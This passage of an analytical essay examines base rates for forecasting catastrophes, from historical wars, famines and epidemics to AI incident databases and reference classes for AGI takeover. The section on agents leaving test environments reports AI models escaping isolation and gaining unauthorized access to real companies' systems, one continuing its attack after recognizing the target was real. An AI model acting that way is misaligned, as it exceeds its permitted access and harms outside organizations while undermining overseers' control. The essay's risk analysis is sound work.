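The strict list has five catastrophes between the year 0 and 1500, and all five struck Europe, the Mediterranean or China, where many written records survive. At the rate of 1500 to 1950, there would have been about 37. Either catastrophes became about seven times as frequent after 1500, or the list is missing about six in seven of the earlier ones.

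Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely. In his larger catalogue, every kind of event seems to become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better farming should have made rarer. He also suspects reporting bias explains why the century from 1850 to 1950 has so many entries.

Old records can exaggerate deaths as well as omit them. The An Lushan Rebellion of 755 to 763 is on the strict list with 13 million deaths, 4.6% of humanity. Historians long estimated such losses from Chinese tax censuses. But *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) points out that a census count may have fallen after a rebellion because there were fewer surveyors and tax collectors to carry it out.

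Steinhardt ran two tests on the number of catastrophes in each decade from 1500 to 1900. The Ljung-Box test checks whether the counts in nearby decades are correlated, and the Wald-Wolfowitz test checks whether high-count and low-count decades each cluster together. Neither showed a significant departure from a constant process (p = 0.36 and 0.26). But neither is designed to detect a steady trend, and a change in reporting could have offset a real change in the rate.

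The low number of catastrophes since 1950 is harder to attribute to gaps in reporting, because modern records are better than older ones. At the 0.1% threshold, Steinhardt counts nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. His count falls from five to one for major wars and from two to one for epidemics, with COVID-19 following in 2019. He thinks the decline in famines may last, because food production and storage have improved. He is less confident about war, because he attributes that decline to American dominance, which he thinks may be weakening.

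Famines account for six of the eleven strict catastrophes since 1500. A forecaster who believes famines on that scale are over can exclude them and keep the same start date, which lowers the rate from 2.1% to 0.9% a year. Only two of the other five events are wars, so even a forecaster who was certain that world wars were over would lower the rate by less.

### How quickly larger catastrophes become rarer

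Steinhardt found that, among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, frequency is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ r, where r is the share of people killed, so catastrophes ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. Since 1500, the rate of events that killed at least 1% has been 2% a year, which implies a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill at least 10%, or about 5% over 25 years.

No event since 1500 has killed 10% of humanity, so the 0.2% annual rate comes from a fitted curve. A direct count from the year 0 includes two such events, the Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, and the Black Death. Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, which halves the 25-year estimate to 2.4%. Starting in 1500 instead of the year 0 raises the rate for 1% catastrophes but lowers the counted rate for 10% catastrophes to zero. The earlier start is easier to defend at the 10% threshold,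 because chroniclers are less likely to have missed events that large.

The curve fits the strict list fairly well. It predicts 8.5 events above 2% and 1.7 above 10%, and the list has five and two. It fits worse for smaller events. It predicts 0.2 catastrophes a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt found only 0.08. He suggests that historians may have missed many of the smaller events, or that the true distribution may have a different shape.

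The distribution bends at the low end and may also bend at the high end. Extending the curve to 100% mortality gives a 0.02% chance of human extinction each year, or one extinction every 5,000 years. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and at that rate its chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 10^26.

### Did war become rarer after 1945?

Researchers have tested wars for a change in rate much more thoroughly than famines or epidemics. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that a person's risk of violent death had fallen greatly over the centuries. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel write in *After the Hemoclysm* that his case for a decline in war rests mainly on two recent periods: the "long peace" since 1945 (a phrase from the historian John Gaddis) and a "new peace" since the end of the Cold War.

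The claim is hard to test because the sizes of wars vary so much. In Clauset (2019), *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the median war is tiny compared with the Second World War, which caused 16.6 million battle deaths. Above about 7,000 deaths, the number of wars of at least a given size falls only to about 30% with each tenfold increase in size. Clauset compares this to human height. If Americans' heights followed this kind of distribution with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A line of these people would contain very long runs of short ones, and a few decades without a giant war could be a similar run.

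In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) suggest that escalation explains why some wars become so large. In conflicts between 1946 and 2008, yearly deaths were about as likely to grow tenfold or a hundredfold as to shrink by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. These data all come from the supposedly peaceful period after 1945, so whatever makes some wars very large was still present then.

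Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years, using an unpublished list of conflicts from the year 60 to 2015. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) has a chapter with a later version of the analysis, in which conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths arrive at a constant rate. The chapter also estimates that the true average death toll is about three times the recorded average, because a limited record usually misses the rarest and largest events. Cirillo wrote in *Forecasting* (2020) that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically".

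Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. He defined large wars as the largest quarter, those with at least 26,625 deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories in which the risk never changed. In 62% of them, some 64-year period was at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

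Spagat and colleagues report that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar result in 2019. He fitted one curve to the sizes of wars from 1816 to the Second World War and another to the sizes of later wars, and could not reject the hypothesis that the two curves had the same slope.

Pinker and Michael Spagat replied to Cirillo and Taleb that nobody can conclude that war hasn't changed without directly comparing the periods before and after 1945. Clauset's counts allow that comparison. If 24 large wars were spread randomly over 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10%. The 62% is higher because it allows the quiet period to fall anywhere in the record. The 62% is fairer if people noticed the long peace because it was quiet, and the 10% is fairer if they had reasons to expect a change in the 1940s, such as the invention of nuclear weapons.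 Neither figure is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

### Studies that let the data choose the date

Other researchers searched for a changepoint instead of assuming one in 1945. In a 2018 University of Oslo blog post, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort analyzed the 51 largest wars in Clauset's data, those with at least 7,061 deaths. The best date for a change in their sizes was February 1965, when the Vietnam War escalated, and the difference between the wars before and after it had a p-value of 0.007. But Hjort had chosen that date because it gave the clearest difference, so the p-value overstates the evidence. A general test for any change was not significant, and a version weighted to detect a changepoint gave p = 0.06. Hjort's co-author Céline Cunen said in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* that the date wasn't "bomb-proof".

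In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, the same researchers, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), modeled the sizes of all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and the most likely date moved to 1950. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds the frequency of the word "anti-war" in texts as evidence. This helps only if the language and the battle deaths changed at the same time, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

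Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed any number of changes and also included civil wars and other conflicts. They ran the search with two penalties for adding a changepoint, because either can mislead. With one of the penalties, the search found at least three changepoints in about 64% of simulations that had no real change. In the Correlates of War data, the searches with both penalties found changes around 1913 and 1946. This record looks more like a very violent period between two calmer ones than a long decline. *Pi-Change* later found the same two dates, but its analysis was set up to favor dates near 1914 and 1939.

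Instead of the Correlates of War list of wars between states, Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths each. The Correlates of War list leaves out early wars unless Britain or France recognized both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, during the colonial conquests. It also begins after the Napoleonic Wars, and both gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was.

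These wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. The chance of so few at the earlier rate is less than 0.01%. The evidence for a decline is weaker when the comparison is with 1900 to 1950 alone (p = 0.07), because fewer wars began per year in that period than in the nineteenth century.

| Study | Wars | Years | What was tested | Result |
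|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | Large conflicts of all kinds | 60–2015 | Timing and size | No change found |
| Clauset | 95 between states | 1823–2003 | Number of large wars | No change found |
| Braumoeller | Between states | From 1816 | Slope of sizes | No change found |
| Hjort (University of Oslo) | 51 largest between states | 1823–2003 | Size | Smaller after 1965 |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 between states | 1816–2007 | Size | Change around 1950 |
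| Fagan and colleagues | All kinds | 1816–2007 | Size | Changes around 1913 and 1946 |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional | 1800–2011 | Number of wars | Fewer after 1950 |

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they test different things. For example, wars could become less frequent without the largest ones becoming smaller. The strong result from Spagat and colleagues depends on small wars. In their data, ten wars with more than 100,000 battlefield deaths began from 1800 to 1950 and four from 1951 to 2011, a rate of 6.6% a year in both periods. But three of those ten began in the 1800s and seven from 1900 to 1950, so the post-1950 rate is about twice that of the nineteenth century and half that of the early twentieth. Whether large wars have become rarer therefore depends on the start date of the comparison.

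Spagat and colleagues point out that these counts are too small to rule out a real decline. Even for wars above the median size, their test would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% slowdown.

A second choice is when the peaceful period begins. Clauset starts it in 1940, so it includes the Korean War. Spagat and colleagues start it in 1951, which puts that war in the earlier, more violent period. They defend this date with historical evidence that the superpowers learned from the Korean War to limit their conflicts. But they wrote after several studies had already picked 1950 from much the same history, so their test isn't fully independent confirmation of the date.

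Dividing deaths by world population makes a decline much easier to find, because the population has grown so much. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) found no evidence of a decline in untransformed war sizes. Spagat and colleagues report that the same study found at least a 66% probability that the risk of dying in battle had fallen since 1947.

Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become more violent. Hjort replies that the adjusted number measures the danger to a randomly chosen person. Braumoeller, according to *Is War Less Deadly?*, preferred to divide by the populations of the countries at war. For a catastrophe threshold defined as a share of humanity, world population is the right denominator. Using it does not require the assumption Clauset criticizes, because the adjustment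 only reflects that a war must kill more people to reach 1% of a larger population.

Battle deaths are also a poor measure of catastrophe. The Taiping Rebellion may have killed 20 million people, mostly through famine and disease, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 killed in action. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that battle deaths fell partly because military medicine now saves soldiers who would once have died. Spagat and colleagues agree, but consider this only one cause of the decline. They add that soldiers' deaths from disease, which the data exclude, have fallen even more.

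There is good evidence that wars in general have become less frequent since 1950, but the evidence about the largest wars is weak. Only the largest wars matter to a forecaster whose threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Extending Clauset's curve from the Second World War to 800 million battle deaths would give a rate of about 0.08% a year, but 800 million is 48 times the battle deaths of the largest war in the data. Until there is better evidence that the frequency of the largest wars has changed, the longer record is the safer basis for estimating it.

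### Catastrophes that leave no historians

Sempere's point that nobody would be left to notice an extinction caused by AI also applies to other causes. Our species' survival for 300,000 years may therefore seem to be no evidence of how large the risk is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, applies this idea to the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago. A much larger impact might have ended the line that led to humans, and a much smaller one might have left the dinosaurs in place. Observers like us could therefore only look back on an impact of about the right size.

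In 2010 Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of suffering some disaster, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving it if it happens. Out of 100 such planets, 50 escape the disaster, 45 lose their inhabitants and five suffer it but remain inhabited. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, then have the disaster in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by more than a factor of five. The bias is larger for deadlier disasters.

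The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against this correction in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Survivors have two pieces of evidence, the events in their past and the fact that they survived, and the correction uses only the first. Suppose the annual chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The probability of surviving 500 years is 0.7% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one. If survival counts as evidence, the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to 0.7%, and the estimated risk for next year is 0.017%. If it doesn't count, that probability stays at 50% and the estimated risk is 0.5%, about 30 times higher.

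Survival can be evidence even when nobody could have observed the alternative. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Thomas's reply is persuasive in cases like this. It is more contentious if the universe has so many inhabited planets that some would survive under either hypothesis, because philosophers disagree about what people should infer from finding themselves on a surviving planet.

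*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom, tries to avoid the problem by using how late Earth formed compared with other planets to set an upper limit on the rate of natural disasters that destroy whole planets. The limit covers only dangers unrelated to human activity, so it does not apply to AI.

The anthropic shadow is small for catastrophes that leave survivors. If Steinhardt's curve held up to 100% mortality, a tenth of the events that killed at least 10% of humanity would kill everyone, and only those would be missing from the record for lack of survivors. Gaps in medieval records probably distort the count much more.

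### A cause that isn't on the list

None of Steinhardt's 17 strict catastrophes involved AI, so the record gives only a background rate, which he put at 5% over 25 years for events that kill at least 10% of humanity. He expected AI to add another 10 percentage points, but left the argument to a later essay. The total of 15% implies about 0.65% a year, roughly three times the background rate. Two thirds of that 15% comes from his judgment about AI, which the historical record cannot test.

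A forecaster could instead ask how often catastrophes come from new causes. All 17 were wars, famines or epidemics, all of which existed long before 230 BC. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 19 chance that the next one will be something else. Multiplying that by the rate of catastrophes since 1500 gives about 0.11% a year, or 1.1% per decade, for catastrophes of at least 1% from all new causes combined, of which AI is only one.

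That estimate depends on how broadly the forecaster defines a cause. The first two of the five epidemics were plague, and the next three were smallpox, cocoliztli (a disease whose identity is still disputed) and influenza. If every disease counts as a separate cause, new causes are common.

Many events also have more than one cause. Steinhardt notes that famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death arrived, and his larger catalogue lists the Taiping Rebellion as both a war and a famine. An epidemic that someone engineered with AI could similarly be counted as both an epidemic and an AI catastrophe.

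## The record of AI systems themselves

AI doesn't appear among the causes of past mass deaths, but AI systems have already caused many smaller harms. Forecasters could count those harms instead, or search AI's history for the date when the danger began.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and Booth (2026) describes it as a crowd-sourced store of media stories. An incident can be a fatal crash, a faked video of a politician or a court filing that cites a nonexistent case.

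The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Under the OECD's definition, which beSpacific quotes, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The monitor also lists hazards, events that could plausibly lead to such harms.

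The broader scope gives a much larger total. The OECD's continuously updated search page (2025) listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026. One of the newest entries was a study in which AI agents in simulated environments developed their own shorthand.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, and 362 in 2025, according to RockCyber's account of Stanford University's AI Index. TechRound reports 346 for 2025, of which 179 were deepfakes. Such tallies can differ because the database keeps adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

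No full-year count for 2026 exists yet, but the database's quarterly summaries show the recent pace. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 incidents that editors added from August to October 2025. Atherton's next two batches contain 108 and 109, and the batch for May to July 2026 contains 148, for a total of 466 in twelve months.

### Why the count can rise faster than the risk

Editors may add an incident long after it happened. Nearly two in five of the first 122 incidents in the latest batch date from before 2026. The total also depends on where editors look. After reading about faked election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press, and about a tenth of the batch concerns Kosovo. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs.

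Even a complete count of incidents would need a measure of exposure, meaning how much people use AI. The number of incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, but if people used AI twice as much in 2025, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%. To know whether that rate fell, a forecaster would need a count of uses that covers chatbots, robotaxis and facial recognition, and no usable figure exists.

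The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the stories into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some and shrinking for others. These shares correct for the growth of AI news, but news coverage is a poor proxy for how much AI is used.

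The kinds of incidents in the database have also changed. In MIT's classification of the entries, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. The share that people caused on purpose has grown, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or robust enough has shrunk. A forecaster estimating the risk of mass deaths would have to separate the few relevant incidents from a total that mostly reflects deepfakes and fraud.

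### The worst harms so far

Some recent entries in Atherton's list involve deaths. They include a US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part, and a mass shooting at a Florida university that ChatGPT allegedly helped the attacker plan. Others are suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. In most of these cases it is unclear how much the AI system contributed.

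Simpler automation has contributed to larger disasters. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software reacted to false sensor readings by pushing the nose down. Each crash killed more than 50 people, the threshold in California's law, but the software followed fixed rules and many people wouldn't call it AI.

Another entry concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people. If better warnings would have saved one in a thousand of them, the failure led to more than 50 deaths. The number of AI catastrophes with at least 50 deaths therefore depends on what counts as AI and what counts as causing a death. Under any definition, there have been none that killed 1% of humanity.

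### Agents that left their test environments

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive called it "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

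The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents had also taken unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation.

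A forecaster could classify the Anthropic incidents as accidents or as loss of control. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. But Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it wasn't. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

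Anthropic's review also gives the number of trials, which the incident databases lack. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one per 47,000. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The incidents occurred across six runs, but four of those involved attacks on the same organization in the same test scenario, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

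This rate applies only to tests of this kind, which ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. It also depends on how many runs had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those runs was three in 1,000.

The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. A database built from news stories would have missed them if Anthropic hadn't looked for them. Other developers may have similar incidents in records that nobody has searched.

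### Estimating disasters from near misses

Engineers in other industries use near misses to estimate the rate of accidents that are too rare to count. American nuclear regulators, for example, look at each event in which some of a reactor's safety equipment failed and estimate the chance that the rest would have failed too. Adding up those chances gives the expected number of meltdowns over the period:

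rate = sum of the chances that each near miss became a disaster ÷ exposure.

Suppose a country's reactors have run for 2,000 reactor-years without a meltdown but with 20 near misses, each of which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown. The expected number of meltdowns is 0.02, or one per 100,000 reactor-years. A forecaster who knew only that there had been no meltdowns would use Sevilla and Erdil's formula to estimate a chance of about 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, which is fifty times higher. Near misses can also raise an estimate if they are frequent or come very close to disaster.

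The method requires a fairly complete record of near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA confidentially and with some protection from penalties. AI developers have less reason to report, because a disclosure can damage their reputation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for reports, including finding new risks and estimating risks for insurance policies.

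Estimating how close each near miss came to disaster is harder. Nuclear engineers can run tests to measure how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on the steps between an AI agent entering a company's systems and a large number of people dying. If one in 1,000 such intrusions led to a catastrophe, the rate in Anthropic's tests would be one catastrophe per 47 million runs. If one in a million did, it would be one per 47 billion.

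Safeguards against AI may also fail together. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a situation that defeats one safeguard could arise in many places at once. And unlike a broken pump, an agent pursuing a goal may look for a way around the remaining safeguards.

### Which start date fits AI?

A forecaster could start counting in 1956, 2012 or 2022, or when autonomous agents arrived. The forecaster can test each date by asking whether the way AI could cause harm changed then. If it did, earlier years provide little evidence about the new danger. If it didn't, the forecaster needs another reason to exclude those years.

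Starting the count in 1956 covers the field's whole history and avoids the choice of a convenient date, but naming a research field didn't create a new way to harm anyone. The programs of the time ran on a few laboratory computers, and their mistakes mostly wasted their programmers' time.

A reasonable start date for accidents with learned systems is 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition. Researchers then turned to systems that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This changed how accidents happen, because a programmer can read and correct a faulty rule, but a trained network can fail on an unfamiliar case for reasons its developers can't find in the code. Facial recognition errors that led to wrongful arrests are an example.

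The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 mainly increased the number of people using AI, which a forecaster can account for by calculating the rate of harm per use instead of per year. But it also changed how people could misuse AI, because someone without specialist skills could now ask a general-purpose system for help with a fraud or an attack. The growing share of intentional harm in MIT's classification is consistent with this change, though the classification covers only harms that the press reported.

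Agents again changed how AI can cause harm. A chatbot's harmful answer has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent can enter another organization's systems on its own. For loss of control, the arrival of agents therefore passes the test for a start date more clearly than the other dates do.

| Start date | What changed | New mechanism of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The field got its name | None |
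| 2012 | Systems learned from examples | Accidents that nobody can trace to a written rule |
| 2022 | Anyone could use a general-purpose system | Misuse by people without specialist skills |
| About 2025 | Agents acted without approval of each step | Loss of control |

The start date for agents is the least precise. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, and its earliest known incidents date from April 2026. Together with OpenAI's incident, these make four known cases by the end of July 2026. Counting from February 2025 gives 2.7 incidents a year, and counting from April 2026 gives 12. Sevilla and Erdil's correction for a window that opens with a known event lowers the second figure to 9.

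A weakness of the test is that its answer depends on how specifically the forecaster describes a mechanism. Software giving a wrong answer that someone relies on has been possible since before 1956, while a model finding a previously unknown flaw and using it to escape a test environment may have become possible only in 2026. Still, the test shows why a single start date for all AI risk is a mistake. The record of agents is less than two years long, so the absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence about loss of control than about accidents.

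### Has AI progress changed pace?

Changepoint methods fail on a record without catastrophes, but measurements of AI systems' abilities are frequent enough to use them. METR, a research nonprofit, measures models' time horizons. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the models themselves usually finish faster than people do. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

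METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The estimate depends heavily on the start date. According to Poleg, METR's fitted doubling time is about 188 days over all years but 129 days since 2023. In one year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.8 at the longer doubling time and 7.1 at the shorter one.

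The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It took the best score at each point from December 2021 to December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in slope. The best fit was April 8, 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The model with this break scored 43.6 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, against 48.8 for a single straight line.

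The analysis uses only 17 record-setting scores, so the date is uncertain. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speedup could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, also found a break in April 2024. The speedup it found was 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold it used to detect an acceleration.

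| Measure | Date of break | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
| METR horizon, original analysis | 2024 | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months |
| METR horizon, Epoch AI's analysis | October 2024 | n/a | 40% faster than before |
| Efficiency in AI research experiments | December 2025 | Doubling in 14 months | Doubling in 3 months |

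The last row comes from *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how efficiently AI systems and human experts use computing power in research experiments. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Epoch AI's data ended in the same month as the break, so its analysis couldn't have detected it. None of these studies can test 2012, because their data begin years later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results, and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so there may be no single date of change, as with the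 coal mines.

The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speedup, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models to improve. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check automatically.

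The scales are also open to question. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's original estimates, the best models had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes from March 2023 until late 2024, when most of the reported breaks fall.

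The acceleration may still be real despite this. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they found that METR's estimates closely match a more direct measure of ability. The essay *General capability* raises a broader objection by comparing Epoch AI's index to IQ. The size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the scale, so going from 115 to 130 may not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. A change in slope could therefore come partly from the scale.

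### Why a capability break is not a risk break

A break in the slope of a capability index means that the speed of progress changed, but the chance of catastrophe may depend on the level of capability. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe only after gaining 45 points on Epoch AI's index from its April 2024 level. It would reach that threshold in late 2029 at the old pace and in early 2027 at the new one. The break would bring the danger forward by two and a half years, but the rate of catastrophe in May 2024 would still be zero. A forecaster who started counting in April 2024 would treat almost three years in which AI could not have caused a catastrophe as evidence of safety.

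A catastrophe depends on more than a system's capability level. Someone must also give the system access to something dangerous, a failure or an attacker must turn it toward harm, and the remaining safeguards must fail. Developers can give a weak system too much access or keep a strong one in isolation. In Anthropic's incidents, the models mostly used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and an open connection let them reach the targets.

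More capable systems can also reduce some risks. According to Axios, OpenAI argues that models skilled at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three to stop after recognizing a real target, though Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The rate of catastrophe could stay the same as capability accelerates if safeguards improve as quickly as attacks, but it could rise even if capability grows steadily when safeguards improve more slowly.

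## Comparing AI with other technologies, species and threats

AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear, so a forecaster may look for a base rate among things that advanced AI could resemble. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses six reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction within 50 years of its arrival, and the share of humanity's resources it would control by then. Both estimates are conditional on someone building superhuman AGI.

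| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources | Where the count begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 6% | The species' arrival |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% | Each invention |
| Product defects | 2.3% | n/a | The product's launch |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% | 31% | 1982 |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | n/a | Differs by threat |
| Governments and companies | n/a | 20% | A recent snapshot |

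These are weighted averages within each class, and the highest extinction estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest. The figures for resources are mostly much higher than those for extinction, but control of resources need not be harmful, since an AI system could run a third of the economy on people's instructions. The 14% for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which Freitas-Groff used as a rough substitute for a share of resources.

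### A newly dominant species

People who worry about AI often point to what humans did to other animals. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived, between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BC. If AGI would affect humans as humans affected megafauna, the base rate of extinction is about 50%.

Freitas-Groff doubted that humans should be the only comparison. Other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knew none had ever wiped out another species. He therefore also divided the human figures by eight, the number of living great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species.

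| Species lost | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The division changes the result far more than the choice of victims does. It treats AGI as a randomly chosen ape or primate, which seems wrong for a system that is superhuman by definition. But being more intelligent than another species isn't enough to endanger it. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and concludes that humans may be a special case. If that is because humans are the most intelligent species, he argues, the danger from AGI could be even greater than these figures.

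Neither version is based on much data. Many species died out and many survived, but a single species caused the losses, so the 50% describes one case. Mammals that people introduced to islands provide more cases. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and new herbivores didn't raise it. These mammals brought unfamiliar abilities to an ecosystem, but they weren't generally more intelligent than the animals already there.

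The mechanism may also differ. Humans drove animals extinct partly by hunting them and spreading disease, and AGI would have no reason to hunt us for food. Freitas-Groff replies that these are ways for a species to expand and use its surroundings without regard for its neighbors, which is also what people fear AGI would do. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, might be a closer comparison, but researchers disagree about how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to their disappearance.

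For megafauna extinctions, the start date is the arrival of humans on each continent. Counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens* would add a very long period before most of the extinctions. The share of megafauna that died out was 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, and 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside earlier humans. A forecaster who uses this class for AI therefore has to decide when AI "arrives" and whether people will have had time to adapt.

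Freitas-Groff also had to convert evidence spanning thousands of years into an estimate for 50 years, which he did in two ways. In the first, AGI acts no faster than a biological species, so it causes almost no extinctions in 50 years. The second measures time in computations, and AGI performs as many in 50 years as humanity did before the megafauna disappeared. The 6.7% in his summary reflects both methods, though a more detailed table gives 8.2%.

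### Earlier inventions

AGI would be an invention, so this class fits it most obviously. Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a route to an extinction-like catastrophe. None had caused human extinction, so he needed a prior. The one he chose, a Jeffreys prior, works like Laplace's rule but adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary safe case instead of one of each. After n inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes it is

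0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

The result depends on how finely Freitas-Groff divided the inventions. For example, a fission bomb and a hydrogen bomb could count as one invention or two. He counted in three ways, and the second column below shows the numbers his estimates imply.

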